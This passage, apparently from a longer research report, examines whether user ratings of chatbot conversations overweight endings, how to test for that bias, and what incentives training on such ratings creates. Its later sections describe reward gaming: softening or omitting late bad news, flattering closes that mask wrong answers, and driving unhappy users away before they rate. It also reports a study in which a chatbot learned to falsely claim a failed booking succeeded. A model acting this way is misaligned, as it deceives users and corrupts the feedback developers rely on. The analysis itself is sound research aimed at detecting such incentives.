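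The study was small, and the workers' agreement on overall impressions was only fair. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023) added 160 conversations in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, for a total of 200 conversations and 600 replies, and also asked workers how satisfactory each reply was. A reply's relevance had a correlation of 0.61 with satisfaction with that reply. The strongest influences on the overall rating were whether the recommender had made the seeker curious about an unfamiliar film and whether the seeker had accepted a suggestion. Their correlations with that rating were both about 0.79 in the first 40 conversations but fell to 0.62 and 0.60 in the larger set. This drop is a reason to be careful with findings based on the 40 conversations alone, including the extra weight of the final turn.

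### Changing only the order

The best way to separate the effect of an ending from the effect of success is to keep the good and bad moments the same and change only their order, as two interface experiments did. The first gave weak support for a recency effect and the second gave strong support. A better overall result cannot explain these findings, though it could explain those of the search studies. But the difference in strength between the two results leaves the size of the effect uncertain, and using an interface is not the same as having a conversation.

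Conversations are harder to rearrange. In the spreadsheet example, an experimenter could not move the working formula to the second exchange and leave the rest unchanged, because the woman would have had no reason to send the next nine messages. The experimenter would need a task with separate parts, such as six unrelated questions, and could then randomize whether the poor answers came at the start or at the end. None of the search or film studies did this with a language model, so they do not show how much a user's rating of a chatbot would change if the same replies came in a different order.

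Recent work on language models has measured satisfaction in long conversations without looking at the order of events within them. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to judge whether a medical-records program met requirements taken from American health-privacy law. The researchers kept 34 conversations, which averaged about 12 turns each. They then looked for features of the conversations that predicted how participants answered a satisfaction survey afterward.

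The researchers started with 21 candidate features of 32 conversations and removed those that were not statistically significant until three were left. Satisfaction was lower when the assistant's replies were longer and when more of its turns supplied requested information, and higher when it took the initiative more often. The researchers interpreted the result for turns that supplied information as a sign that dumping information on users puts them off. However, the number of these turns had a correlation of 0.98 with the total number of turns, so people may only have disliked long conversations, which would fit the search results on effort. All the features were totals, averages or proportions, so the same blunder would count equally in the second turn or the last.

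The study weakens one defence of end-of-conversation ratings, which is that the last exchange matters because it shows whether users got what they came for. That defence assumes users can tell, and these programmers often could not. On average, they rated their agreement with the assistant's verdicts 3.27 out of 4, but the verdicts scored only 0.38 against those of two experts on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. In one case, the requirement concerned procedures for creating passwords, and the participant strongly agreed with the assistant's answer even though it cited code for resetting them.

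Task success also dropped out of the satisfaction model, and the researchers conclude that being correct did not drive satisfaction. But with only 32 conversations, the model could easily have missed a real link. The gap between agreement and accuracy is much better established, and it is enough to justify their warning to developers against optimising an assistant for their satisfaction formula. Doing so would probably make wrong answers more convincing.

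## Testing a set of ratings for ending bias

Ratings that track how a conversation ends are not necessarily biased, because the ending often shows whether the system solved the problem. The ratings may simply reflect that result, as they may have done in the film conversations that Siro and colleagues studied.

Some psychologists doubt that people overweight endings at all. *Questioning the End Effect* reproduced results that look like an end effect, found evidence that other processes caused them, and concluded that moments don't gain influence merely by coming last. Mah and Bernstein gave children and adults small gifts such as toys and candy, sometimes one gift and sometimes a better and a worse one in either order. They found little sign of the peak-end rule in how satisfied people were. A developer therefore can't assume the bias is present and has to test for it in the ratings being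 used.

### A fair weight and an unfair one

Suppose a man asks an airline's chatbot to rebook a cancelled flight. For four exchanges it collects his details and offers flights he doesn't want, and he rates each exchange 3 out of 5. In the fifth it finds one that suits him, and he rates both that exchange and the whole conversation 5. His five ratings average 3.4, so his overall rating is 1.6 points higher, entirely because of the ending. If the airline wants to know whether the chatbot gets people onto flights, 5 is the right score.

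Suppose a woman asks the same chatbot how long she has to claim compensation. She also rates the first four exchanges 3, and in one of them the chatbot tells her she has two years, when the limit is one. In the fifth, it compliments her on explaining the case clearly and wishes her luck. She rates that exchange 5 and the conversation 5. Her conversation deserves a score near the bottom of the scale if it is judged by success at the task.

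The two sets of ratings are identical, so no calculation on the ratings alone can separate the fair weight from the unfair one. The developer has to choose a measure of value and get information about it from another source. If the airline cares about the average experience rather than success, for example, both ratings are 1.6 points too high.

Researchers who build automatic scorers for conversations don't agree on a measure either. According to *SKG-Eval* (2026), a plain average of turn scores is biased against conversations that improve and too lenient with those that get worse. Its formula for a conversation of T turns, with turn scores Qᵢ between 0 and 1, is

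S = Σ wᵢQᵢ + λβ

The weight wᵢ is proportional to e^(0.1(i − 1)), so later turns count for more. β is the slope of a weighted straight line through the scores, and λ is 5 × T/20. The method limits the total to between 0 and 1. Suppose the first five turns of an invented ten-turn conversation score 0.4 and the last five score 0.8, and a second conversation has the halves swapped. Both average 0.6, but the formula gives about 0.80 to the one that improved and 0.40 to the one that got worse. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, tests weights based on the opposite premise, that early turns disproportionately influence how good a conversation seems. A developer could conclude from the same ratings that users underweight endings if the yardstick is *SKG-Eval*, or that they overweight them if it is the plain average.

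### The regression

The usual first test is a regression like the one on the financial company's calls, but it needs a rating for every turn as well as for the whole conversation:

R = c + w_m · M + w_p · P + w_e · E + error

R is the overall rating, c is a constant, M is the mean of the turn ratings, P is the turn rating furthest from neutral, and E is the rating of the last turn. Replacing P with separate terms for the best and worst turns is safer, since a very good turn and a very bad one may not affect R equally.

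Here too, the mean already includes the last turn, so w_e is only the last turn's extra weight, and it is zero if that turn counts like any other. Suppose each ordinary turn adds a times its rating to the overall score, and the last turn adds b times its rating. Leaving P aside, the total is a·T·M + (b − a)·E, so w_m = aT and w_e = b − a. With invented values of 0.6 for w_m and 0.25 for w_e, each ordinary turn in a twelve-turn conversation has a weight of 0.05 and the last has a weight of 0.30, six times as much.

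To check how much of that extra weight is justified, the developer can add a term for the chosen measure, such as w_s · S, where S is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. If w_e then falls to nearly zero, the ending mattered because it reflected whether the task succeeded. If w_e hardly changes, something else about the ending is raising scores. S should come from a log, an automatic test or an expert, because the user's answer in the same survey may be more positive after a friendly goodbye.

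The closest real example gives some support to a recency effect. Smith and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with one of four chatbots, mark each reply as they went and rate the conversation at the end. When they regressed the final rating on the mark for each turn, later turns generally had larger coefficients. This is better evidence than most because every conversation stopped after six messages from each side, so the workers did not choose when to stop. They were also making small talk in character, with no problem to solve, so the last reply could not reveal a solution. But some faults only appear late, such as a chatbot repeating or contradicting itself, and a late reply with such a fault may deserve the extra weight. The study also had only about 70 conversations per chatbot.

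Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found the opposite pattern in 1,131 Chinese-language conversations. In their study, 51 people brought their own questions to 25 others who acted as search assistants. The researchers tried many ways of weighting the turns and checked how often each one predicted which of two conversations the same user had rated higher. Giving early turns more weight worked best, but the gain was small, and the characteristics of the turns mattered far more than their position. Using the mean of the users' own turn ratings, accuracy was 86.6 percent with equal weights and 87.8 percent with the best weights for position.

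The two studies also collected their turn ratings at different times. Smith and colleagues' workers rated each reply before they knew how the conversation would turn out, while Chu and colleagues' users rated the turns after it was over. A user who already knows that the assistant found the answer may rate every turn higher. The ending would then influence all the turn ratings, and the last turn would account for less of the overall rating, so turn ratings collected afterward can hide ending bias.

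Another approach is to let a neural network learn the weights. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) hypothesizes that users give some successes and failures more weight than others, and uses attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each turn. This may predict ratings better than fixed terms for the peak and the end, but it does not help judge the ratings themselves, since a network that learns to predict biased ratings will learn the bias too.

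### Why the estimates are unstable

The mean rating, the peak rating and the last turn's rating tend to rise and fall together. The mean includes the other two, and the last turn is often also the best or the worst, because people leave when they have what they want or have had enough. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin (2008), in *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, add two causes. Impressions persist, so one pleasant moment tends to follow another, and people perceive the same thing differently, so some give higher numbers throughout. Using theory and data from earlier studies, they show that these causes can make the peak-end average and the plain average closely associated. A good fit for the peak-end rule is therefore weak evidence that people don't average their impressions.

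Overlap also makes each coefficient less precise. The variance of the estimate of w_e is

σ² / [(n − 1) · Var(E) · (1 − r²)]

where σ² is the variance of the error, n is the number of conversations, Var(E) is the variance of the last-turn ratings and r² is the share of that variance that the other predictors explain. If the mean and the peak explain 80 percent of the variation in the last turn, the variance is five times what it would be without overlap, and the developer needs five times as many conversations for the same precision. If the last turn is the peak in every conversation, r² is 1 and no amount of data will separate w_p from w_e. Only their sum means anything. Stock goodbyes, which made the service calls hard to learn from, leave Var(E) close to zero.

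The last turn differs from the others in another way, because the user decides where it falls. Chu and colleagues built a model in which a user carries on after turn t only if she still has patience and is not yet satisfied:

P(continue) = pₜ(1 − sₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability that the user still has patience, and sₜ is the probability that she already has what she needs. If pₜ is 0.9 and sₜ is 0.2, she continues with probability 0.72 and stops with probability 0.28. Users who leave with no answer and no patience account for 0.08 of that 0.28, so two in seven of those who stop are giving up. Their last turn is bad because they gave up there, and the regression may attribute to that turn a judgment they formed several turns earlier.

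A better design measures the value of each moment separately from its place in the sequence. In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020) had 66 men rate several hundred pictures of women one at a time, twice, a week apart. The men later saw sequences of four or seven of these pictures, without choosing where a sequence ended, and rated each sequence as a whole. The average of the individual picture ratings predicted the overall ratings better than the peak-end rule did, although the peak and the end each still had some predictive power. A chatbot company could borrow part of this design by having annotators rate replies without seeing how the conversation ended.

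### Crossing the result with the goodbye

An experiment can go further than any regression on logged ratings. The experimenter gives participants a task with an answer that can be checked, and assigns each of them at random to one of four versions of the chatbot. It either solves the problem or fails, and then closes with either a warm message or a neutral one. The two closing messages should be about the same length and add nothing about the task. Suppose the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, come out like this (the figures are illustrative):

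| | Warm close | Neutral close | Gain from warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Unsolved | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Gain from solving | 1.1 | 1.5 | |

Solving the problem raises the rating by 1.3 points on average, and a warm closing message raises it by 0.6. If the ratings are meant to measure success, all of the 0.6 is ending bias, because the warm message did not help solve the problem. If they are meant to measure average experience, part of the 0.6 is justified. For example, if the warm message makes the last of ten turns 3 points more pleasant, the average rises by 0.3, and the other 0.3 is bias.

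More worryingly, a warm close raises ratings twice as much after a failure as after a success, which the averages don't show. With a neutral close, failed conversations rate 1.5 points lower than successful ones, and a warm close recovers 0.8 of those points. If real ratings looked like this, a developer who tested the closing message only on successful conversations would measure half of its effect on failed ones.

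Detecting that difference takes far more people than detecting the average effect of warmth. Smith and colleagues' conversation ratings had standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.3 on a 5-point scale. With a standard deviation of 1.2, a test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect of 0.6 with about 30 people in each of the four groups. Detecting the 0.4 gap between the two gains takes about 280 per group. All four groups should run at the same time, because Smith and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because the pool of crowdworkers changed.

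The experimenter also has to decide whether participants in the unsolved groups can tell that the chatbot failed. If they can, the experiment measures how much a kind goodbye leads them to forgive the failure. Otherwise, it measures how well a kind goodbye hides an error, which matters more for questions about law or medicine, where users often can't check the answer.

A company won't want its live product to give users wrong answers on purpose, but it can still randomize the closing message after the chatbot has answered, then use logs or expert checks to find out which answers were right. Because the closing message comes after the answer and can't change it, warm and neutral closings can be compared fairly among right answers and among wrong ones. The comparison between right and wrong answers is less reliable because correctness isn't randomized, and people with hard problems may rate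 differently to begin with.

### Who answers

The calculations above assume that everyone gives a rating, but on live products almost nobody does. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5 percent of video views, and that viewers click on fewer than 2 percent of those questions. That is at most about one answer per 10,000 views.

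The few users who answer are not typical. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, studied a large commercial recommender system at Google, where users answered about 2 percent of surveys, and found that the response rate rose with the satisfaction score. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 users would give a 5 and 400 would give a 2, so the true average is 3.8. If 4 percent of the happy users and 1 percent of the unhappy ones answer, the company receives twenty-four 5s and four 2s, which average 4.6.

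Their remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which counts each answer in proportion to how unlikely it was. The satisfaction model is trained to minimise

Σ ℓ(s, ŝ) / P(answer | user, item, context)

over the surveys that users answered. Here s is the user's score, ŝ is the model's prediction, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and a second part of the same network estimates P. In the example, each 5 gets a weight of 25 and each 2 a weight of 100, and the weighted average is exactly 3.8. Because a few huge weights can make training erratic, the researchers limited them to a middle range and accepted that some bias would remain. Capping the weights at 50 in the example gives an average of 4.25.

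In a live test, the weighted model reduced signs of unsatisfying use overall, most of all among people who seldom answer surveys, but slightly increased them among those who answer most often. The weights can correct only for reasons to answer that appear in the data about the user, the item and the context. If a warm goodbye puts someone in the mood both to answer and to give a 5, and the data doesn't capture that mood, the weights will be wrong.

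Optional answering can also bias a randomized experiment. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated A/B tests in which the two versions of a product satisfied people equally, but 15 percent of users answered the survey for one and 9 percent for the other. Because satisfaction was related to willingness to answer, the share of satisfied users appeared about 7 percentage points higher for the first version. A friendly goodbye before a rating box could easily produce a similar gap in response rates. The researchers recommend predicting the missing answers from what the company knows about each user, and found that complicated models did not necessarily do this better than simple ones. But they knew what drove both answering and satisfaction in their simulation, and a company won't. Low response rates also make larger groups necessary. At 2 percent,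 a company has to show the survey to 14,000 people in each group to get 280 answers.

Personality also affects ratings. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues added a story to an experimental chatbot, with questions that measured how agreeable and extraverted the listener was. Of 760 users who had the chance to hear it, 307 rated their conversation. Those who chose to hear the story gave an average rating of 3.63, and those who declined gave 3.00. Among listeners, more agreeable people gave higher ratings (β = 0.316, p = 0.02), but the link with extraversion was not significant. Together the two traits explained only 4.5 percent of the variation in ratings. Personality is a larger problem when comparing listeners with those who declined, because the story may have improved the conversation or may only have attracted people who rate generously.

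Randomization spreads agreeable people evenly between the groups if everyone answers. For logged ratings, it helps to compare conversations from the same user, as Chu and colleagues did.

Hiring outsiders to rate every conversation solves the response problem, but their ratings often differ from users'. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, had staff at Amazon mark each reply in 687 spoken conversations as acceptable or not, and rate each conversation from 1 to 5. The average of the marks correlated reasonably well with the staff's ratings but not with the users' own. The researchers suggest this is because the staff could reread the conversation, while users may have forgotten parts of it. The staff also supplied both the marks and the ratings, which would make the two agree in any case. Chu and colleagues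 found that the median of three outsiders' ratings matched the user's exactly in a third of conversations, and in 62 percent when they merged the top two grades. A weight for the ending estimated from annotators' ratings may therefore not apply to users.

### When the question appears

Li and colleagues show their question during the video, once a viewer has watched seven seconds or half of it, so that the answer reflects a real viewing experience. Many viewers can therefore answer before they see how the video ends. But viewers who swipe away after three seconds never see the question, and they are probably among the least satisfied. A rating box at the end of a chat has the same problem, since a user who closes the window in anger doesn't reach it.

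The time between the ending and the question also matters. Lim and colleagues' review of earlier work mentions a study in which the peak-end rule seemed to hold only when people gave their judgment soon afterwards, and another in which the bias disappeared when participants weren't distracted. A developer can test the effect of timing by asking a random half of its users immediately and the other half the next day. If w_e is much smaller in the second group, asking immediately was producing part of the ending's influence. But by the next day, some people will have discovered that the answer was wrong, and fewer will reply. The regression should therefore include S, and the developer should compare response rates before interpreting the coefficients.

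### A checklist of mistakes

Most of these mistakes leave a trace that a developer can look for before training on the ratings.

| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Treating all of the ending's extra weight as bias | w_e shrinks sharply when the regression includes an independent record of success |
| Trusting w_e when the predictors overlap | w_e changes size or sign between random halves of the data, while the predicted ratings barely change |
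| Testing a chatbot that always ends the same way | Last-turn ratings hardly vary, and w_e has a very wide confidence interval |
| Collecting turn ratings after the user knows the result | Early turns score higher in successful conversations than annotators who haven't seen the ending would rate them |
| Mixing generous and strict raters | The coefficients shrink when each user's ratings are compared only with that user's other ratings |
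| Testing a warm close only on solved problems | The effect looks small, and there are no ratings from failed conversations to check it against |
| Running the versions on different days | The score of an unchanged chatbot moves as much as the difference between versions |
| Ignoring who answers | Response rates differ between versions, or rise with the score |
| Leaving out people who quit | Annotators find more failures in unrated conversations than in rated ones |

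## What a system gains by managing how a conversation ends

When a developer trains a system on ratings that give extra weight to the end of a conversation, improving the ending earns the system more reward than an equal improvement earlier in the conversation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that an incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward a system receives during training. Such an incentive can exist even if the system has no plan and the developer has no bad intentions. It follows from the ratings, so a developer who has estimated how much weight they give each part of a conversation can calculate the incentive before training the system.

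Suppose that users rate conversations from 0 to 10 according to the regression formula from the previous section, with invented weights:

R = 0.4M + 0.3P + 0.3E

The rating depends on the mean, the peak and the last turn. In a ten-turn conversation, making an ordinary middle turn one point better raises the mean by 0.1 and the rating by 0.04. The same improvement to the last turn raises the rating by 0.34, with 0.04 coming through the mean and 0.3 through the last turn's own weight. If the last turn is also the peak, the improvement adds another 0.3, for a total of 0.64, which is sixteen times the gain from the middle turn.

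Conversation A has ten turns, each worth 6, so its average, peak and last turn are all 6 and its rating is 6.0. Conversation B has nine turns worth 4 each and a last turn worth 9. Its average is 4.5 and its peak and last turn are both 9, so its rating is 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.2. B's user gives the higher rating even though the first nine turns were worse than A's.

The system could raise conversation A's rating to 7.2 by improving only the last turn by about 1.9 points. Improving a single earlier turn instead would take about 3.5 points, because that turn would become the peak but not the ending. Spreading the improvement evenly over the nine earlier turns would take about 1.8 points per turn, or about 16 in total. The last turn's effect relative to an ordinary turn's grows with the length of the conversation, because each ordinary turn is a smaller part of a longer average. A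 last turn that isn't the peak has 8.5 times the effect of an ordinary one in a ten-turn conversation, and 23.5 times in a thirty-turn one.

The same weights make a late mistake lower the score more than an early one. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* warns that one misunderstanding at the end of an otherwise excellent conversation could produce a very low score. If the first nine turns are worth 8 each and the last is worth 1, the formula gives 3.5, less than the 4.0 for a conversation in which every turn is worth 4.

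The formula gives the system a reason to neglect the middle turns but not to make the early ones worse, since every point lost there still lowers the overall rating by 0.04. It also doesn't distinguish between ways of improving the last turn. If the improvement is a working answer, the incentive is a good one. In the airline chats, meeting the customer's need mattered far more than a warm last message, so a chatbot that can solve the problem gains far more by solving it. But a kind sentence is much easier to produce than a correct answer, and when the chatbot has no correct answer, a kind sentence may be the only improvement available.

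### Sharing one score among many replies

The training algorithm receives only a transcript and one number, not these marginal gains, so it still has to solve the credit assignment problem.

The simplest solution is to treat every reply alike. Reinforcement learning ordinarily spreads one score over the whole conversation, as Li (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, points out. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction (2026)* gives a common version, in which the algorithm generates several conversations from the same starting prompt and compares their final rewards:

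advantage = (R − average R of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Every word the system wrote in a conversation gets that conversation's advantage. If the group is conversations A and B, the average is 6.6, the standard deviation is 0.6, and the advantages are about −1 and +1. Training then makes B's nine replies worth 4 each more likely and A's ten replies worth 6 each less likely. If every user gives the same rating, the advantages are all zero and the system learns nothing.

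The Alexa developers tried a slightly finer rule. In a conversation of T turns with a final score of R, they gave each reply R/T, unless the user's next message was negative, in which case the reply got 0. Each reply in conversation B would get 0.72. If the user had responded angrily to three of the poor replies, those three would get 0, but the other six would still get as much as the last reply.

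Dividing credit for the rating equally among replies doesn't remove the incentive to manage the ending. Conversations with a good middle reply get only slightly higher ratings than those with a bad one, so over many conversations the pushes for and against that reply nearly cancel. Conversations with a good last reply get much higher ratings. The average effect on each reply therefore approaches its marginal gain, which is 0.04 for the middle reply and 0.34 for the last. The number of conversations needed to distinguish a difference from random variation in the ratings rises with the inverse square of the difference, so the middle reply needs about 72 times as many. With limited data, a system could learn a good deal about endings and almost nothing about middle replies.

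Discounting gives later replies more credit for a final rating than earlier ones. It multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each turn that separates it from the reply. When the only reward is a final rating R, the reply at turn t of a T-turn conversation gets γ^(T − t) × R. With γ = 0.9, the first of ten replies gets 39 percent of the rating. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, tried values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in a simulation that gave a reward at every turn. With only a final rating, even 0.5 would give the first of ten replies 0.2 percent of it. A developer who chose such a value would favour endings even if users' ratings were perfectly fair.

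A third approach is to learn how much each reply contributed. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes, after which participants reported how positive they had felt. They trained a reward model r to give each utterance a score so that the scores add up to the final rating, by minimising

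(R − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ))²

where sₜ is the conversation so far and aₜ is the next utterance. Many different splits have the same sum, and the model settled on nearly equal scores for everything. Llama-2, an open language model from Meta, became worse on all eight of the study's measures after training on them. Human judges said they would use it again in 11 percent of samples, against 28 percent for the original. Adding a second signal, whether the listener's face looked positive after each utterance, raised this to 42 percent. The researchers ran each training procedure only once, but the result suggests that a final rating alone doesn't contain enough information to find the replies that earned it.

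*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback (2025)* uses a language model to divide a conversation's final score among its utterances, based on the transcript. Human evaluators preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained with earlier methods. However, the model is instructed to look for salient utterances, which could shift credit towards the most intense moments, much as memory does.

How the score is divided can matter more than whether to train at all. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, trained a model to pursue social goals, such as getting a good price, in conversations with another model. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored how well it had met its goal, out of 10, on a set of difficult scenarios:

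| How the final score became a reward for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Every utterance gets the full score | 5.61 |
| One chosen utterance gets the full score | 6.64 |
| The utterances divide the score in proportion to their contribution | 6.74 |
| Each utterance gets its own fraction of the score, and the fractions need not add up to 1 | 7.21 |
| No reinforcement learning, only imitation of GPT-4o's conversations | 6.76 |

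Three of the four methods did no better than imitation, and equal credit did much worse. The best version of the system, which also rewarded building relationships and seeking knowledge, scored 7.81 when the model assigning credit could read the whole conversation and 6.69 when it could read only what came before each utterance. Reading the whole conversation helps when the final score is a sound measure, but it also lets the ending influence the label on every earlier turn, which is a disadvantage when the ending already has too much influence on the score.

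Better credit assignment can therefore strengthen the incentive to manage endings. *TRACE (2026)* describes temporal-difference learning, an old technique that estimates how much each step changes the value of the current situation. Suppose a model predicts a rating of 6.0 when conversation B begins, 4.5 after the nine poor replies and 7.2 after the last. If each reply's reward is the change that followed it, the nine poor replies share −1.5 and the last gets +2.7. These rewards would be just as accurate if the last reply had produced the same gain with only a compliment. Li's method is gentler because it adjusts each turn's share of the common advantage without changing its sign, so B's poor replies would still get some reinforcement.

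A developer can weaken the link between how a conversation ends and how its turns are rewarded by rewarding turns for something other than the final score, so that a good middle turn gets some reward however the conversation ends. Two methods do this. *MICA (2026)*, which trains emotional-support chatbots, combines an immediate reward for each turn with the rewards that follow it. *EIBench (2026)* uses a simulated user, rewards each turn for the change it produces in the simulation, and reserves the final score for evaluation.

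### When any reply could be the last

In open chat, the assistant usually doesn't know which reply will be the last, because the user can leave at any time. Let h be the chance that the user leaves after a given reply. Ignoring the peak, improving that reply by one point raises the expected rating by 0.4/T through the average and by 0.3h through the ending. The ending's contribution ranges from zero when the user is certain to stay to 0.3 when she is certain to leave.

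Averaged over all replies, h is the number of conversations divided by the number of replies. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their transcripts and collected 1 million conversations with about 2.5 million turns, so about 40 percent of the replies were the last in their conversation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context (2026)* reports that, in another collection, conversations with Perplexity, an AI search engine, averaged 1.6 replies, so 63 percent of replies were the last. Conversations averaged 7.5 replies with ChatGPT and 11.2 with Google's Gemini, so 13 and 9 percent of replies, respectively, were the last.

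These averages don't show how often the first reply is also the last. *ThoughtTrace (2026)* found that conversations with one question and one answer make up over 60 percent of WildChat and 67 percent of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection. *Screen Before You Serve (2026)* found that 24.3 percent of conversations with a customer-service agent in live use had a single user message. So a first reply that is one point more pleasant gains an extra 0.18 through the ending at WildChat's rate and 0.07 at the customer-service agent's.

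Features that help only at an ending, such as a closing summary, a compliment or an offer of more help, still have a positive expected gain on every reply. They are easy to add, so training favours a polished close each time, even though most users of a product with long conversations will read it and carry on. The assistant can also learn to recognise messages that signal an ending, such as "thanks, that's all I needed", where h is close to 1, and save its best close for them. The same argument applies to thumbs feedback, with h replaced by the probability that the user rates this particular reply.

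The possibility that a reply is the last also discourages replies whose benefit comes later. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. The assistant can guess, giving a reply worth 7 that ends the conversation with a rating of 7. Or it can ask what she means, which is worth only 4 but leads to an answer worth 9. If she stays, the average is 6.5 and the peak and last turn are both 9, so the rating is 8.0. If she leaves, it is 4. With h as the chance that she leaves, the expected rating for asking is 8 − 4h, which beats guessing only when h is below 25 percent. At the customer-service agent's rate, the two options are almost equal. At WildChat's rate, asking yields at most 5.6. Real users may be more likely to stay when the assistant has asked them something, which would make asking better than these figures suggest.

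Serban and colleagues give a similar example of a user who wants to discuss politics. A joke might please her for one turn and then disappoint her when the system can't debate. A short news item pleases her less at first but may prompt factual questions that the system can answer well. Their system aimed to maximise satisfaction over the whole conversation, which favours the news item only if she stays long enough to ask those questions.

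### What the chatbot controls and what the company controls

The wording of the last reply is only one way to influence a rating. The effects in this table use the same invented formula.

| Lever | Possible effect on the rating | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The final message | One point of improvement adds 0.34, or 0.64 if it is also the peak | The chatbot |
| Where bad news goes | In a ten-turn conversation with nine turns worth 6, moving bad news worth 2 from the last turn to an earlier one raises the rating from 3.4 to 4.6 | The chatbot, if it has the news early enough |
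| When to wrap up or prolong | One more turn, worth 5, would lower conversation B's rating from 7.2 to 6.0 | The user decides, but the chatbot can sound finished or ask a question |
| When the rating prompt appears | After its ninth turn, conversation B would have got 4.0 | The company, unless something the chatbot writes triggers the prompt |
| Who is asked | Six users would give 8 and four would give 3. If two of the four leave before rating, the average rises from 6.0 to 6.75 | The company, though the chatbot can affect who stays |

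Some of these ways of raising the rating can serve the user. Someone whose flight is full is better off hearing so early, while there is time to look for another, and telling them early also raises the rating. But when bad news arises late, the chatbot can no longer move it earlier and can raise the rating only by softening it or leaving it out. In the table's example, replacing the bad news with another turn worth 6 would raise the rating to 6.0, more than moving it would.

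In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. The chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the users could not see, and they tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

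A system can raise its rating by keeping the user in the conversation after a poor stretch or by ending it after a good moment. Conversation B, for example, would have been rated 4.0 had it stopped after nine turns. The tactics that deployed chatbots use at goodbyes, discussed later, mostly concern keeping the user in the conversation.

The least obvious way a chatbot can affect its ratings is by influencing who gives one. The Alexa team dropped unrated conversations from the training data, so a reply that drove away an unhappy user didn't count against the chatbot, while one that kept him long enough to score the conversation 1 did. This created an incentive to lose unhappy users quickly, although nobody on the team wanted it and a chatbot would probably struggle to learn to do so. The company can remove the incentive by counting unrated conversations as something other than missing data,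 and it can ask for ratings at a moment that the chatbot's wording doesn't affect.

### From incentive to behaviour

An incentive does not guarantee that the system will learn the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training, low capacity and convergence on a local optimum as reasons why a system may never act on an incentive. The Alexa reward model had limited data. On held-out conversations, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with users' real scores, and its mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always predicting the mean. A model that predicted users' scores so poorly could have passed on little of whatever weight they gave to endings.

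Carroll and colleagues note that optimising over longer periods gives a system more opportunities to manipulate people. To learn to build a whole conversation towards a strong ending, the algorithm must connect early choices with a reward many turns later. But a system trained one reply at a time can learn to polish the ending, since that takes only one reply.

Other reward signals can outweigh the ratings, as in the earlier example of a reply that corrects the user's mistake. If ratings have a tenth of the weight, a compliment that makes the last turn one point more pleasant adds 0.034 to the total reward, and a 0.05 penalty for flattery more than cancels it. But that penalty will not apply to a reassuring summary of a wrong answer.

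Many training pipelines also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, called the reference model. Lee and colleagues give the usual objective, which is to maximise

E[r] − κ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, KL measures how far apart their probabilities are, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest case, where the model chooses one reply and training runs to its optimum, a behaviour that earns Δ more reward has its odds multiplied by e^(Δ/κ). If the reference model ends 5 percent of its replies warmly and κ = 0.1, a gain of 0.34 raises that share to 61 percent, while a gain of 0.04 raises it to 7 percent. With κ = 0.5, the larger gain raises it only to 9 percent.

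The penalty therefore works well against small gains and against behaviours that the reference model almost never shows. A behaviour with odds of one in a million would still be rare after the same thirtyfold increase. The penalty protects much less against warm closings, since polite chatbots already produce them often. Raising κ would limit warm closings, but it would also limit useful improvements.

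Training also can't reinforce behaviour that a system never tries, but Williams and colleagues' results weaken this defence. They started from a version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to be safe, and their method discovered new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies. They expected this to slow the learning of harmful behaviour, but it appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The algorithm apparently needed only small differences between acceptable replies to find changes that increased the reward. However, their simulated conversations were one or two exchanges long, so the model had no long middle to neglect and could not learn the timing that conversation B rewards.

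## What models trained on user approval have learned to do

Several companies and research groups have trained models on human approval and then examined how the models behaved. Some of the models became too agreeable, and models in one simulation learned to deceive users. These studies are evidence of what a model will do for a good rating, but most deal with single replies and none isolates the ending of a conversation, so they don't measure how much the rating depends on the last few lines.

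### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

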